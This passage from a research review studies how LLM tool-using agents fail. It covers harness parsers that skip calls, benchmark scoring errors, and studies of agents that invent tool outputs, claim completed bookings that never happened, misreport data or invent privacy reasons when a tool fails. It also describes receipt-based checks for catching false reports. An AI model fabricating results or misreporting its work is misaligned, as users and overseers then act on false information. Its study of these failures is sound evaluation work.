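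The simple chain from the previous section gives a rough way to check whether these failures look like a series of independent slips or like one early event that ruins the whole run. In that chain, every step has the same chance of success and one failure ends the run. The linear workflows have 2.4 actions on average and the branching ones 3.8. With Claude's success rates in its own harness, the chain predicts that 52% of failures on linear workflows and 70% on branching ones will be partial. The actual figures were 69% and 49%. For GLM-5.2 in its own harness, the chain predicts 33% and 63%, and the actual figures were 38% and 22%.

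Both models therefore ended more branching workflows with no action executed than accumulated slips would produce. The comparison is crude, because real tasks differ in length and difficulty, but it suggests a common early cause. For GLM-5.2, the cause is fairly clear. In 47% of all branching cases, it reached an action without the evidence it needed and executed nothing. This early failure ruins the run, as the binary view requires, but it comes from poor investigation by an agent that was using its tools.

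Runs in which the agent never tried to act should mostly fall into a residual category of failures with no executed action and no attempted action with missing evidence. This category covers roughly 2% to 24% of workflow failures in the models' own harnesses, but about 60% for DeepSeek on linear workflows in the shared harness. So even a 2026 model can fail mostly before taking any action, although the same model rarely did so on the same tasks in its own harness.

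Another way to test the binary view is to find where each run first goes wrong. If agents either start properly or never start, most failed runs should go wrong at the first step. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, replayed each run call by call and recorded the first call that could not be executed, for example because it named a missing tool, used an identifier that didn't exist or came before a required step. They counted a run as failing at its first action if the task needed a tool and the agent never called one.

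The models tested were GPT-5.4, from 2026, and GPT-4.1 and Llama-4 Maverick, both from 2025. On 200 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, GPT-5.4 in a plain ReAct loop made an invalid call in 61 runs. Only about 10 of those runs went wrong at the first action. On average, the first invalid call came after about 44% of the calls in the run. None of the 61 runs recovered, and another 17 failed even though the environment had accepted every call. So at most about 10 of the 78 failures, or 13%, can be cases where the agent never got started.

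The same calculation for all three models, on these tasks and on 200 more from the ToolSandbox benchmark, gives upper limits between 12% and 21%. These limits are approximate because the rates were rounded, but all are well below half.

However, an accepted call can still be wrong, as when an agent changes the wrong booking with a valid request. Rezaeian and colleagues also ran 164 airline and retail customer-service tasks, where the environment accepted every call in 95% of GPT-5.4's runs but the agent succeeded in only 43%. About nine in ten of the failed runs contained no invalid call. These results are strong evidence that agents usually start and keep using their tools, but weaker evidence that the early steps were right.

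Some agents also repair their mistakes. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 a plan to follow on the function-calling tasks, it made an invalid call in 106 of 200 runs and still succeeded in 88% of those. In an example from Rezaeian and colleagues, an agent tries to delete a contact by using a phone number as the identifier. The system rejects the call, so the agent searches for the contact, gets the proper identifier and deletes the contact. Claim (c) does not allow for this outcome, because the agent neither reports a failure nor invents a success. Recovery depends heavily on the setup, since none of the 61 runs in the plain loop recovered.

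### Whether partial work is worth anything

A defender of the binary view could accept all these counts but argue that they measure the wrong thing, because the opening steps of a task are often the easiest and any agent that starts at all will complete a few. Someone who wanted an appointment gains little if the agent only looks up her record. If partial credit mostly rewards steps like this, failures scored as partial are total failures for the user.

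This objection is strong against counts of accepted calls, because a lookup scores the same as a payment. It is weaker against the workflow figures, which count only actions that change something. In the compliance case, the agent had submitted the report, stored its receipt and scheduled the deadline, and only the closing step remained. A colleague who knew what had been done could read the missing rule and finish the job.

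Strict scoring can also fail runs that are almost entirely right. Lin and colleagues print a case in which Claude Opus 5 had to assess a refund when proof of cancellation was unavailable. It completed the required lookups and issued no refund, but it labelled its decision "block" where the benchmark expected "defer". The difference might matter to the customer, because "block" closes the request and "defer" leaves it open. Even so, the model did more than complete a few easy opening steps.

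In some tasks, half the work is also worse than none. In its unfinished logging job, GPT-5.6 Sol changed the configuration of a live system but did not do the check that should have followed. Scoring this as "one of two actions completed" makes it sound like half a success, when the system's owner might have preferred no change at all. The objection is therefore right that the number of finished steps is a poor measure of value, but that number can overstate the value as well as understate it.

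None of this supports claim (a), which is about what agents do rather than what their work is worth. A narrower claim, that failed runs seldom leave work someone can build on, might still be true. To test it, researchers would have to give people unfinished runs and measure how much effort they save compared with starting again. The answer would also depend on the agent's final message. Three completed actions out of four are useful to a colleague who knows which one is missing, but if the agent reports that the filing is closed, nobody will look for the missing action. Lin and colleagues score the calls, the resulting state and the formal decision, and Rezaeian and colleagues score the calls and the outcome, so a partly completed run in either study could still have ended with a false report.

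## The case that the pattern comes from the harness and the scoring

A published failure rate depends on the model, the harness that runs its calls and the method that scores the result. Both the harness and the scoring can make failures look more all-or-nothing than the model's behaviour is. A harness can drop a call that the model wrote, and a scoring method can give a nearly finished task the same zero as an untouched one. The evidence for the harness effect is strong in one test setup. The effect of scoring is more mixed, because some methods hide invented results instead of exaggerating them.

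### How a parser can end a run before the tool starts

The clearest example comes from the text loop in which Gurram tested 13 models. Suppose a model answers the clinic request with the six illustrative lines below, all in a single response.

| Line | What the model writes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thought: I need the patient's record first. | Nothing, since a thought has no outside effect. |
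| 2 | Action: get_patient_record | The model names a tool. |
| 3 | Action Input: P-1043 | The call is now complete, and the harness could run it. |
| 4 | Observation: current medication, vitamin D tablets | The model writes the tool's output itself. No query has run. |
| 5 | Thought: There is no interaction with ibuprofen, so I can book. | The model reasons from the invented record. |
| 6 | Final Answer: No interaction found. The patient has an appointment with Dr Lin on 12 November. | The parser finds this label and ends the run. |

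The harness sets no stop sequence, a string that would make the model stop writing, so it receives all six lines at once. Its parser gives priority to a final answer over an action, so it returns the text of line 6 to the user and never runs the call in lines 2 and 3. The receptionist reads that there is no interaction, but the real record lists warfarin, which interacts severely with ibuprofen. The call would also be skipped without lines 4 and 5, if the model went straight from the action input to a final answer.

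In the wrong-argument experiment, the nine proprietary models produced 1,350 runs, and no tool ran in 469 of them. The parser rule accounts for 462 of these. This weakens the idea that the models never tried to call their tools. In nearly every run without a tool result, the model had requested a tool but did not wait for the result. A developer can fix that with a few lines of code, without switching to a different model.

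The judge model found an invented result in 272 of these 469 runs, or 58%. The parser ends a run whether the agent refuses or invents an answer.

Gurram lists three changes that would remove much of this fabrication. The harness could stop the model after the action, reject a final answer that follows an unexecuted action, or use native function calling. If the harness stopped the model after line 3, the parser would find an action and no final answer. The harness would then run the query and add the real record to the text, and the model would continue from "warfarin".

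### What a better interface fixes

The interface can change how often a model calls tools. Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from 2024, called tools in 61% of its runs in the text loop and in 93.5% under native function calling, so the share of runs without a call fell from 39% to 6.5%. Gurram gives no fabrication rate for the native interface, but fabricated execution of the whole answer requires that no call ran, so it could have affected at most 6.5% of those runs.

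This comparison covers a single model, and the two setups may differ in more than the parser. The text loop didn't show models the parameter schemas, which specify what arguments each tool accepts, whereas native interfaces normally do. That omission has a large effect of its own, since GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on runs without a planted error rose from 28.2% to 54.5% when Gurram re-ran it with the schemas visible. Many of its failures in the original setup were apparently malformed calls, made because it had to guess the format.

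Newer models' results can also depend on the harness, though not necessarily on this parser rule. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, tended not to get started in the shared harness used by Lin and colleagues, but it rarely had that problem in its own harness.

The harness argument is limited because the model still wrote the invented results, including the vitamin D tablets in line 4 and the appointment in line 6. The parser also applied the same rule to every model, so the rule can't explain why the models behaved so differently. GPT-4o called a tool in all 50 of its runs and GPT-4.1-nano in 99% of 200, while Gemini-2.0-Flash did so in 5% of 200. Three models, Gemini-2.0-Flash, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-Turbo, produced 391 of the 469 runs without a call. The parser's rule explains why the invented text reached the user, but the text was there because the model tended to keep writing after its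 own tool call.

Fixing the harness should also change the mix of failures, because runs that now end before the first call would go on to make real calls. Some would succeed, and others would fail at the second or third step and count as partial. The binary pattern should therefore be weaker in a well-built harness, although Gurram's data don't include a full set of runs to confirm this.

### Other ways for the harness to interfere

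A harness can also remove a result that the model obtained. Long runs produce more text than a model can usefully read, so developers cut old material. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) describes a trimmer in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, that shortens tool outputs of more than 500 characters once they are more than two turns old. Anthropic's guidance for long-running agents also recommends clearing old tool results. If the clinic agent read a long patient record early on, the list of drugs might be gone by the time it wrote its report. Any drug it then named could be a guess, even though the trace would show a successful lookup.

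The simulated user can also cut a run short. In tau-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service, a language model plays the customer and writes a termination marker when the conversation is over. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a run in which a customer asked GPT-5, a 2025 model, to cancel a ticket because of a family emergency. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered a new booking for $186. The simulated customer agreed but put the termination marker in the same message, so the run ended before GPT-5 could make the booking.

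Someone reading only the conversation might see an agent that promised a booking and didn't make one. The score was no more reliable, because the benchmark expected the database to stay unchanged. The run earned full marks, but it would have earned zero if the agent had made the booking the customer wanted.

### What each scoring method can detect

All-or-nothing scores count partial and total failures the same, so they can't be used to test claim (a), that few failed runs are partly complete. They can also be similar for agents that fail in very different ways. In the earlier calculation, the agent that made occasional slips passed 72.9% of its tasks and the one that often skipped its tools passed 65.9%, although nearly all of the first agent's failures were partial and few of the second's were.

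The main scoring methods differ in what they compare, and so in which failures they can detect.

| Method | What it compares | Does partial work show? | Does an invented report show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | The answer's words with those of a reference text | No | No, if the invention contains the expected words |
| Final-state check, central to tau-bench | The database at the end of the run with the expected one | No, since an unfinished task scores 0 | Only if the agent claims a change that the check expected and didn't find |
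| Milestones, as in ToolSandbox | The trace with a list of key events | Yes, for events on the list | Only if a milestone covers the final message |
| Check of every call and value, as in Gurram's validator | The calls, arguments, resulting state and reported values with the correct ones | Yes, through a separate check on the required tools | Yes, if the program can extract the claim from the text |
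| LLM judge, a language model that grades a run | The material it receives with a reference or a list of criteria | Only if it receives the trace | Only if it has the evidence and uses it correctly |

A final-state check works well for actions that change something. If the clinic agent invents the appointment, the calendar has no entry and the run fails. But lookups don't change the database. An agent that skips the interaction check, invents its result and then books the appointment leaves the database in the same state as an agent that ran the check. The benchmark can catch this only by also checking the calls or the final message. Tau-bench can include such checks, but a task's score reflects only the checks its designers wrote for it.

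Milestones give credit for partial progress, so they are better suited to claim (a), but somebody has to choose them in advance. If the list contains "reads the record" and "creates the appointment", an agent can pass both without checking the drugs. An agent may also miss a milestone and still do the job if it finds a legitimate route the designers didn't think of.

Gurram's validator has the broadest coverage, but it needs tools whose correct output a researcher can recompute, which is possible for a simulated weather service and much harder for a live web search. Another weakness is that Gurram developed its text-extraction rules while looking at some of the data it would later score. The validator also checks values against the task as a whole without checking that each belongs to the right person or place, so an answer that swaps two patients' results might pass.

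### The same runs with very different scores

The choice of scoring method can matter more than the choice of model. Gurram scored the same 306 Gemini-2.0-Flash traces in two ways. About 194 traces (63.4%) passed word matching and about 17 (5.6%) passed the validator, so at least 177 passed word matching but failed the validator.

The word-matching rule passes an answer if the first 20 characters of the reference appear near its start, or if it contains any word of more than three letters from the reference. The references were mostly descriptions, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so an accurate forecast for Mumbai passes, and so do an invented forecast and the reply "I could not get the weather". Word matching therefore hides a binary pattern of success and invention rather than creating one, because it counts both inventions and honest failure reports as successes.

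The human annotators did better than this rule but made a similar mistake. Gurram checked the 18 answers on which the validator had disagreed with the majority of the annotators, who hadn't seen the correct values, against replayed tool outputs. The outputs supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none, with two cases undecided. One person made these comparisons, and the validator relies on the same replayed outputs, so the test isn't fully independent. Still, the tool's output is the right standard for judging whether an answer matches what the tool returned. More careful reading wouldn't have solved the annotators' problem, because they lacked the information they needed.

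This also undermines validating LLM judges by their agreement with annotators, because a judge could score well by accepting the same plausible inventions as the annotators. Earlier versions of Gurram's paper measured how well several judges agreed with two annotators, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. Word matching scored 0.049, a majority vote of three models scored 0.432, and GPT-4o-mini alone scored 0.567. Gurram has since withdrawn the two-annotator agreement figures and added a third annotator.

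Scoring answers against the descriptive references also missed most of the effect of a planted error. The validator measured a 22-point rise in the error rate, but the LLM judges understated the effect by a factor of about five to nine, and word matching rated the answers as better with the error than without it. If an agent reports Manchester's temperature as London's, the answer still fits the description "weather in London".

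Better reference answers would help, but they also need checking. In 38% of the tasks the validator could check, the stored answer key contradicted the user's request. A judge that followed such a key would fail a correct agent.

### How missing calls became evidence of robustness

One of Gurram's early results shows how easily a measurement can go wrong when nobody checks whether a tool ran. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, treated Gemini-2.0-Flash's supposed 95% rejection rate for wrong arguments as a sign of robustness. But it counted a rejection whenever the planted error did not appear in a tool call, even if the model made no call.

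No tool ran in 190 of the model's 200 runs, and those runs account for its entire 95% rejection rate. In the ten runs with a call, the wrong argument was never rejected. GPT-4o-mini's supposed 60% rejection rate likewise equals the share of its runs without a call.

In the second version, Gurram already attributed most of Gemini's figure to missing or invented calls, but still used the rejection rates of all 13 models to argue that rejecting bad inputs and recovering from them are unrelated abilities. Gurram withdrew that argument in the third version.

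The third version also withdrew a claim about a safety monitor, a program that withholds an answer when it detects signs of trouble. The second version had reported that the monitor reduced hallucination in every model that called tools regularly. On Qwen2.5-7B, the monitor withheld 166 answers, 75 wrong and 91 right by the paper's own labels. That is 45% wrong, compared with 55% of all the model's answers when the monitor was off, so withholding the same number at random would have caught more errors. The rate of wrong answers fell mainly because the monitor withheld so many answers, both right and wrong.

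These corrections make the third version more credible than the first, but they are also a good reason to treat any single figure from the project with some care. The project has one author, and several of its main results changed within months once the scoring improved.

### Errors in benchmark verdicts

Scoring errors aren't confined to one project. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared the official verdicts of four tool-use benchmarks with expert judgements. Three annotators read the full trace of each of 496 runs, which took about 11 minutes of annotator time per run. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%). The agents were two 2026 models, Kimi-K2.6 on tau²-bench (a successor to tau-bench) and MiniMax-M2.7 on the other three benchmarks.

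| Benchmark | How it scores a run | Runs checked | Verdicts the experts disagreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau²-bench Retail | Database state, plus checks on the agent's messages | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | An LLM judge looks for expected claims in the answer | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, version 4 | Form of the calls, plus the state of a simulator | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
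| LiveMCPBench | An LLM judge writes criteria and applies them | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

On tau²-bench, eight of the 11 errors were passes wrongly scored as failures. In one, a traveller cancelled two reservations and asked what the remaining flights would cost. The agent made all five expected calls, left the database in the right state and correctly answered $708. It failed because the benchmark looked for the characters "1628", a total that included the cancelled reservations.

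The other three errors were passes that should have been failures. A customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred her to a human without calling the return tool. The benchmark counted an unchanged database as correct, and its other criteria didn't require the return, so the agent received full marks.

These errors affect both claims about failed runs. A fully successful run that a benchmark wrongly marks as failed contains neither partial completion nor invention, so it lowers the share of failures with each. A run that did nothing but passed is missing from the failures. The Berkeley benchmark can also end a run after a mismatch and count it as a failure, even if the agent would have corrected the mismatch in a later step.

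LLM judges add random variation. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same 95 LiveMCPBench tasks 23 times with the same agent and settings, and the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. If every task had independently had a 69.4% chance of passing, the standard deviation would have been about 4.7 points. A real test should vary less than that, since some tasks are surely easier than others. Part of the variation comes from the agent, which can act differently in each run, and part from the judge, which writes new criteria for each task every time. The experiment can't separate the two. A single run is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent can do a particular task.

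The audit used one agent per benchmark, so the error rates might differ for other agents, and it wrongly files the flight example under retail. Vaghasiya and colleagues also present their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, whose verdicts matched expert judgement in 95.5% of 420 runs. It first checks the resulting state with a program, and an LLM judge can't overrule a failed check. That design makes sense, but the comparison with the other benchmarks uses different tasks and models, so it doesn't show that Tool-Veritas would have scored their runs more accurately.

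### False reports among successful runs

A study of failed runs misses anything the agent invented in a run that passed. Cao and colleagues looked for such cases in tau-bench with three models from 2025. They kept the original test of success and added six conditions. The agent had to follow company policy, describe that policy correctly, do what it claimed to have done, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. GPT-5 judged every run, including those in which it was the agent.

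| Model | Retail, original success rate | Retail, with the six conditions | Airline, original success rate | Airline, with the six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the runs originally scored as successes broke at least one condition, depending on the model and domain. Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on retail tasks under the original scoring and lower under the stricter one. Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline runs and agreed with the judge on 124. They didn't check the runs that the judge had cleared, so the judge may have missed some violations.

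Many of these violations don't involve invented results. For example, an agent may offer compensation that the policy forbids. The category closest to invention is inaccurate data, which appeared in 27 of Mistral's 63 flagged airline runs, eight of Kimi's 36 and two of GPT-5's 32. Those runs make up roughly a third of all Mistral's airline successes, 8% of Kimi's and under 2% of GPT-5's. The category also includes arithmetic mistakes, so these figures overstate invention, but the difference between models is large.

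In one run, Kimi-K2-Thinking moved a traveller to the correct flights and earned full marks, although it had told the traveller that the second flight left at 5 p.m. and the tool had returned 23:00. In another, GPT-5 looked up a customer who claimed to be a Gold member, and the record listed her membership as "regular". GPT-5 still described her as a Gold member when it passed the case to a human colleague. In both runs, the database and every action that the benchmark checked were correct.

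These runs belong in the grid's bottom right cell, where the agent completes every step but misreports the result. Claim (b) covers only failed runs, so even if the claim is true, it doesn't apply to these. Measuring how often an agent's reports are false requires checking successful runs too.

### Signed receipts for tool calls

One way to check a model's report is to compare it with a record the model cannot write. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) proposes that the software running the tools issue a receipt for each call. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, the number of results, key facts from the output, and hashes of the input and output, which are short codes that change if the data change. The software signs the receipt with a secret key and gives the model only the receipt's identifier.

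The model then writes its answer and labels each factual claim as coming directly from a tool, from inference or from some other source, and cites the receipt that supports it. A program looks up the receipt and compares its details with the claim. It flags an appointment reported by the clinic agent if there is no receipt for `schedule_appointment`, or a mention of five emails if the search returned three.

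Basu tested the system on 1,800 prepared responses in four languages, of which 1,200 contained a planted error. It detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never took place, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. Checking a response took less than 15 milliseconds.

The planted errors were probably easier to find than natural ones. Basu simulated a fabricated call by inserting an identifier that matched no receipt, which a simple lookup can detect. An agent that invents an appointment is more likely to mention it in an ordinary sentence with no identifier. In that case, the system depends on the model to label its claims, and models did so in only about 85% to 92% of responses. The system treats an unlabelled response as unsupported, which is cautious but would also flag accurate answers.

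Comparing the answer with the record of tool calls may matter more than signing that record. If the harness keeps its own log, the model can't alter it, so a program could check the answer against the log without cryptography. Signing becomes useful when the record passes through other systems before somebody checks it.

Receipts are useful for studying all-or-nothing failure mainly because they can measure work and honesty separately. They show which steps ran, and any claim without a matching receipt may be invented. If a clinic's agent made two real lookups and reported an appointment it never booked, the run would count as both partial completion and fabricated execution. Receipts can't show whether the agent made the right request, since looking up the wrong patient also produces a valid receipt.

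## What decides whether an agent admits a failure or invents a result

Claim (c) is that once a tool has failed, the agent either admits it or makes something up. Which it does depends a lot on how the failure reaches the model. A signalled failure is marked as an error, as when the clinic's interaction check returns a timeout, and the model only has to pass the error on. An unsignalled failure is marked as a success but contains nothing usable, as when the same check returns a success code and an empty field, so the model has to work out for itself that something went wrong.

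### Failures with and without an error mark

Sethi and colleagues included both kinds of failure in their one-value test, which sorts answers into honest reports, hedged answers, unfaithful refusals and fabrications. They count the last two as dishonest. For example, when the tool returns "#Zx!!" where an account balance should be, they count the model as dishonest if it claims it can't look up balances, or if it gives either "#Zx!!" or an invented figure such as $4,182.30 as the balance without a warning.

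Of the 1,024 items, 336 contain a request outside the tool's declared purpose. A refusal that gives this as the reason is accurate, but the judge model tended to label such refusals unfaithful. The human annotator rejected all ten of these labels in the validation sample, so Sethi and colleagues based their main analysis on the other 688 items.

The main model was Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 2025. When the prompt told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 97 of its responses (14.1%) were dishonest, and all but one of those were fabrications. The rate depended heavily on the type of failure, with 86 items for each type.

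| What the tool returned | Marked as an error? | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A placeholder reading "[REDACTED]" | No | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | No | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date information | No | 18.6% |
| A response without the needed field | No | 14.0% |
| An empty result | No | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | No | 3.5% |
| A server error | Yes | 0% |
| A timeout | Yes | 0% |

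Sethi and colleagues call the split between signalled and unsignalled failures "categorical rather than graded". The signalled failures support this, with no dishonest responses in 172 items, but the unsignalled failures don't, because their dishonesty rates differ by a factor of 13. Cut-off responses led to three dishonest answers in 86, a rate much closer to that for timeouts than to that for redacted values.

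The rates seem to follow how closely the returned text resembles an answer. A placeholder or garbled string fills the field where the value belongs, while a cut-off response visibly lacks a value. Redaction ranked first and corruption second under all four prompts for which Sethi and colleagues give this breakdown, although the order of the other types changed. Dishonesty in this test almost always followed an unsignalled failure, but the model still avoided it on about 81% of the items without an error mark.

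The 45.3% is also less alarming than it looks, because the fabrication label includes answers that repeat the placeholder as though it were the value. A user who reads that the balance is "[REDACTED]" won't act on a false number. Sethi and colleagues count these answers together with invented balances, so we don't know what share of users would have received a made-up figure.

They also tested Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but report only how much the rates changed between prompts. Adding the instruction to rely on the tool's value raised fabrication by 17.5, 6.2 and 15.3 percentage points respectively, compared with 5.5 points for the main model. They don't break down the results for the three extra models by failure type, so the clean result for signalled failures comes from the main model alone.

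### When the user insists on an answer

A second benchmark seems to contradict that result. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), Zhu, Xie and colleagues gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had plainly failed. A web page hadn't loaded, an attachment was missing, a program had crashed, the system had denied permission, or the data were out of date. Each model received the user's request and the record of the failure, and answered each task twice under each of three sets of instructions. All 3,600 responses were labelled by hand.

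Under ordinary instructions, 22.8% of the responses claimed a success that hadn't happened, such as verifying a page that never loaded, and 28.3% included specific details that the model couldn't have known. The models include two from 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, so the models' age doesn't explain the difference from the zero that Sethi and colleagues found.

Whether an agent admits a failure or invents a result depends mostly on pressure from the user. Zhu and colleagues divide their 100 tasks into five groups of 20: neutral requests, urgency, an expected answer, a forced choice, and pressure to conceal the failure. For their original three models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron Super 3), the false success rate was near zero in the first three groups and 85% in the forced-choice group. The average across all five groups was 28.5%, so the rate under pressure to conceal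 the failure was at most about 57%, and probably not far below that.

In Sethi and colleagues' study, users simply ask for a value, so its items are closest to the neutral group. For such requests, both studies found that models almost never misreport a failure marked as an error.

The 85% in the forced-choice result partly measures how readily models accept the answer format a user asks for. Suppose the clinic's interaction check crashes and the receptionist writes, "Just tell me, safe or not safe?" Either answer is an unsupported claim, so the agent can be honest only by refusing the format. Accepting it is still a serious problem, since a hurried receptionist could easily ask this way, but it is different from volunteering a false result.

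Each group also contains different tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording. An unlucky choice of 20 tasks probably doesn't explain a gap between almost nothing and 85%, but a proper test would word each task in all five ways. Zhu and colleagues also report no second annotator, so the consistency of the labels is unknown.

Zhu and colleagues' figures give one hint that reports can fall between honesty and full invention. Invented details were 5.5 percentage points more common than false claims of success, so at least 5.5% of responses contained invented details without a claim of success. An agent might, for example, admit that an attachment never opened and then describe what it probably says. Zhu and colleagues recorded whether each response disclosed the failure, but they don't report how often disclosure and invention occurred together, which is the figure most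 needed for claim (c).

### Failures that look like data

Models can also get things wrong after a marked error when nobody is pressing them. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 multi-step tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. The agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B from 2024, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2025 and DeepSeek-V4 from 2026. A program broke one tool at a chosen point in each task, but the agent could still reach the answer another way.

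After a tool failure, the agents still got the right answer in 45.6% of 2,100 runs. In 37.1% they either reported that they couldn't obtain the answer or gave none, and in 17.3% they stated something wrong or unsupported. Claim (c) leaves out recovery, which was the most common outcome.

When the operating system denied access to a file in Kaynar and colleagues' tests, 15.3% of runs ended in a wrong or unsupported answer. Sethi and colleagues' rate was zero, but the two studies label different things. Kaynar and colleagues count an agent as fabricating even if it can't open one file, finds another and miscalculates from it. They also ran every task without introducing a fault, but they don't report how often the agents were wrong in those runs, so ordinary mistakes can't be subtracted.

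The models differ too. In a separate experiment, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task, the tool and the moment of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | Right answer | Wrong or unsupported answer | Honest failure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data, marked as a success | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
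| An explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

After a denial, DeepSeek-V4, the most capable agent, gave no wrong or unsupported answers, as Sethi and colleagues' results would predict. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest, gave such answers in 33% of runs, contrary to that prediction. With partial data, DeepSeek-V4's rate rose to 25%. Because only the content of the result changed, this is good evidence that it affects how agents fail.

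Partial data is dangerous because an agent may not notice that anything is missing. In one example, an agent had to add up revenue from a table, but the tool returned only half the rows. The agent added those rows correctly and reported a total of $32,000, when the right answer was $48,750. It invented nothing in the ordinary sense, and it couldn't admit a failure it hadn't noticed. The choice that claim (c) describes arises only if the agent knows that the tool has failed.

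To support this account, Kaynar and colleagues report that agents that retried a failing call three or more times fabricated less often (7.0%) than those that retried at most once (20.7%). That comparison is weak because they counted only retries of visible errors, so every run with partial data falls into the low-retry group, where these runs raise the fabrication rate. For denials alone, the rate was between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

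Failures that return no error also occur in real services. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent deliberately altered queries to commercial data services from 27 vendors through Monid, a company that provides access to them all. When a service's published description gave the rule for acceptable values in a form a program could check, all 111 queries that broke the rule returned an error. In 110 of these cases, Monid's software checked the query against the description and stopped it before it reached the vendor. When the rule appeared only in prose, 44 of 61 such queries failed without any error. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, and the sample covers only services available through it.

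In one people-search service, the department filter accepts "it" but returns zero results for "information_security", again with a success code. Li and colleagues gave such searches to twelve models, from Llama-3.3 (2024) to Grok 4.6 (2026), and examined the 94 runs that ended with no results. In 11 of these runs, the model first tried another value, but never found the right one. One model went from "information security" to "security" to "cybersecurity", which couldn't help because the description never mentioned "it".

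The final answers were more varied than Sethi and colleagues' labels suggest. Most hedged, for example by saying that the database might not cover all companies. In 28% of the runs, the model stated without a hedge that no such people existed. In 12% it invented a figure, such as five to seven million engineers at US companies. When the same models ran searches that returned real rows, they didn't claim that nothing existed, so the false denials came from the empty result.

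Hedging, an answer between admission and invention, was common in Li and colleagues' test and almost absent in Sethi and colleagues', partly because the two studies define it differently. Sethi and colleagues count an answer as hedging only if the model gives a value with a warning, while Li and colleagues count any expressed doubt about what an empty result means. An empty search is also more ambiguous than a garbled bank balance, since sometimes there really are no matches.

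Small differences in wording can decide whether a response is labelled honest or fabricated. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models, all from 2024, on failures that were not signalled to the model, and labelled 56.6% of their responses as fabrication. In one of these responses, after a tool had returned a null value, the model told the user that no profile data seemed to be available for the requested ID. A similar response, which said that the model had been unable to retrieve the profile, counted as honest. Many readers would take the two to mean nearly the same thing, so a label this strict will make responses look more dishonest than users would find them.

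Under a neutral prompt, the models in Singh's tests invented a privacy or policy reason for the missing data in one of 396 responses. After Singh added a standard instruction to prioritise privacy and data security, they did so in 15 of 380. Nine of the 15 involved a tool that fetched medical records. If our clinic's agent had such an instruction and the record system returned nothing, it might tell the receptionist that privacy rules prevented it from reading the allergy list, and the clinic would then have no reason to suspect a broken database.

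### Whether anybody can check

Whether an agent admits a failure may also depend on whether anyone else can see the result. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, an ICML workshop paper, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs from tau²-bench by agents using eight models from late 2025 and early 2026. Advani searched the last message of each of the 1,730 failed runs for phrases that claim completion, such as "has been processed", and phrases that admit a problem, such as "I cannot".

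| Area | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the system. In telecom, the simulated customer also controls part of it and can check whether a fix worked. Advani suggests that this independent check discourages false claims, which is plausible because a customer whose phone still has no signal is unlikely to accept that the problem is solved. However, Advani presents this as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only area of this kind and has just 15 false successes.

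The labels could account for some of the gap. Many of the completion phrases concern refunds, bookings and returns, so they might miss false claims about phone settings and leave many of those messages in the ambiguous group. Even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, though, the share would rise only to about 21%, less than half the rate in the other two areas. The honest group is also broader than its name suggests, since it includes runs in which the agent transferred the customer to a human or was still asking permission to proceed.

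A larger problem is that some of the runs recorded as failures may have been successes. In the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues described earlier, tau²-bench had scored eight successes as failures among 112 retail runs. If Advani's retail runs contained such errors at the same rate, they would make up nearly a third of the recorded failures. An agent that truthfully announced a completed return in one of those runs would be counted as a false success. The audit used a different model, so this is only a rough estimate of the error, but it suggests that the airline and retail figures are too high.

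False successes also ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Advani found that in this reasoning the model often explained why an action should have worked without checking whether it had. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, though, removing the written reasoning raised the rate of wrong or unsupported answers from 17.3% to 25.6% and did not change the rate of correct answers. Reasoning seems to help a given model notice bad data, but a model that reasons at length can still claim false successes more often than one that doesn't.

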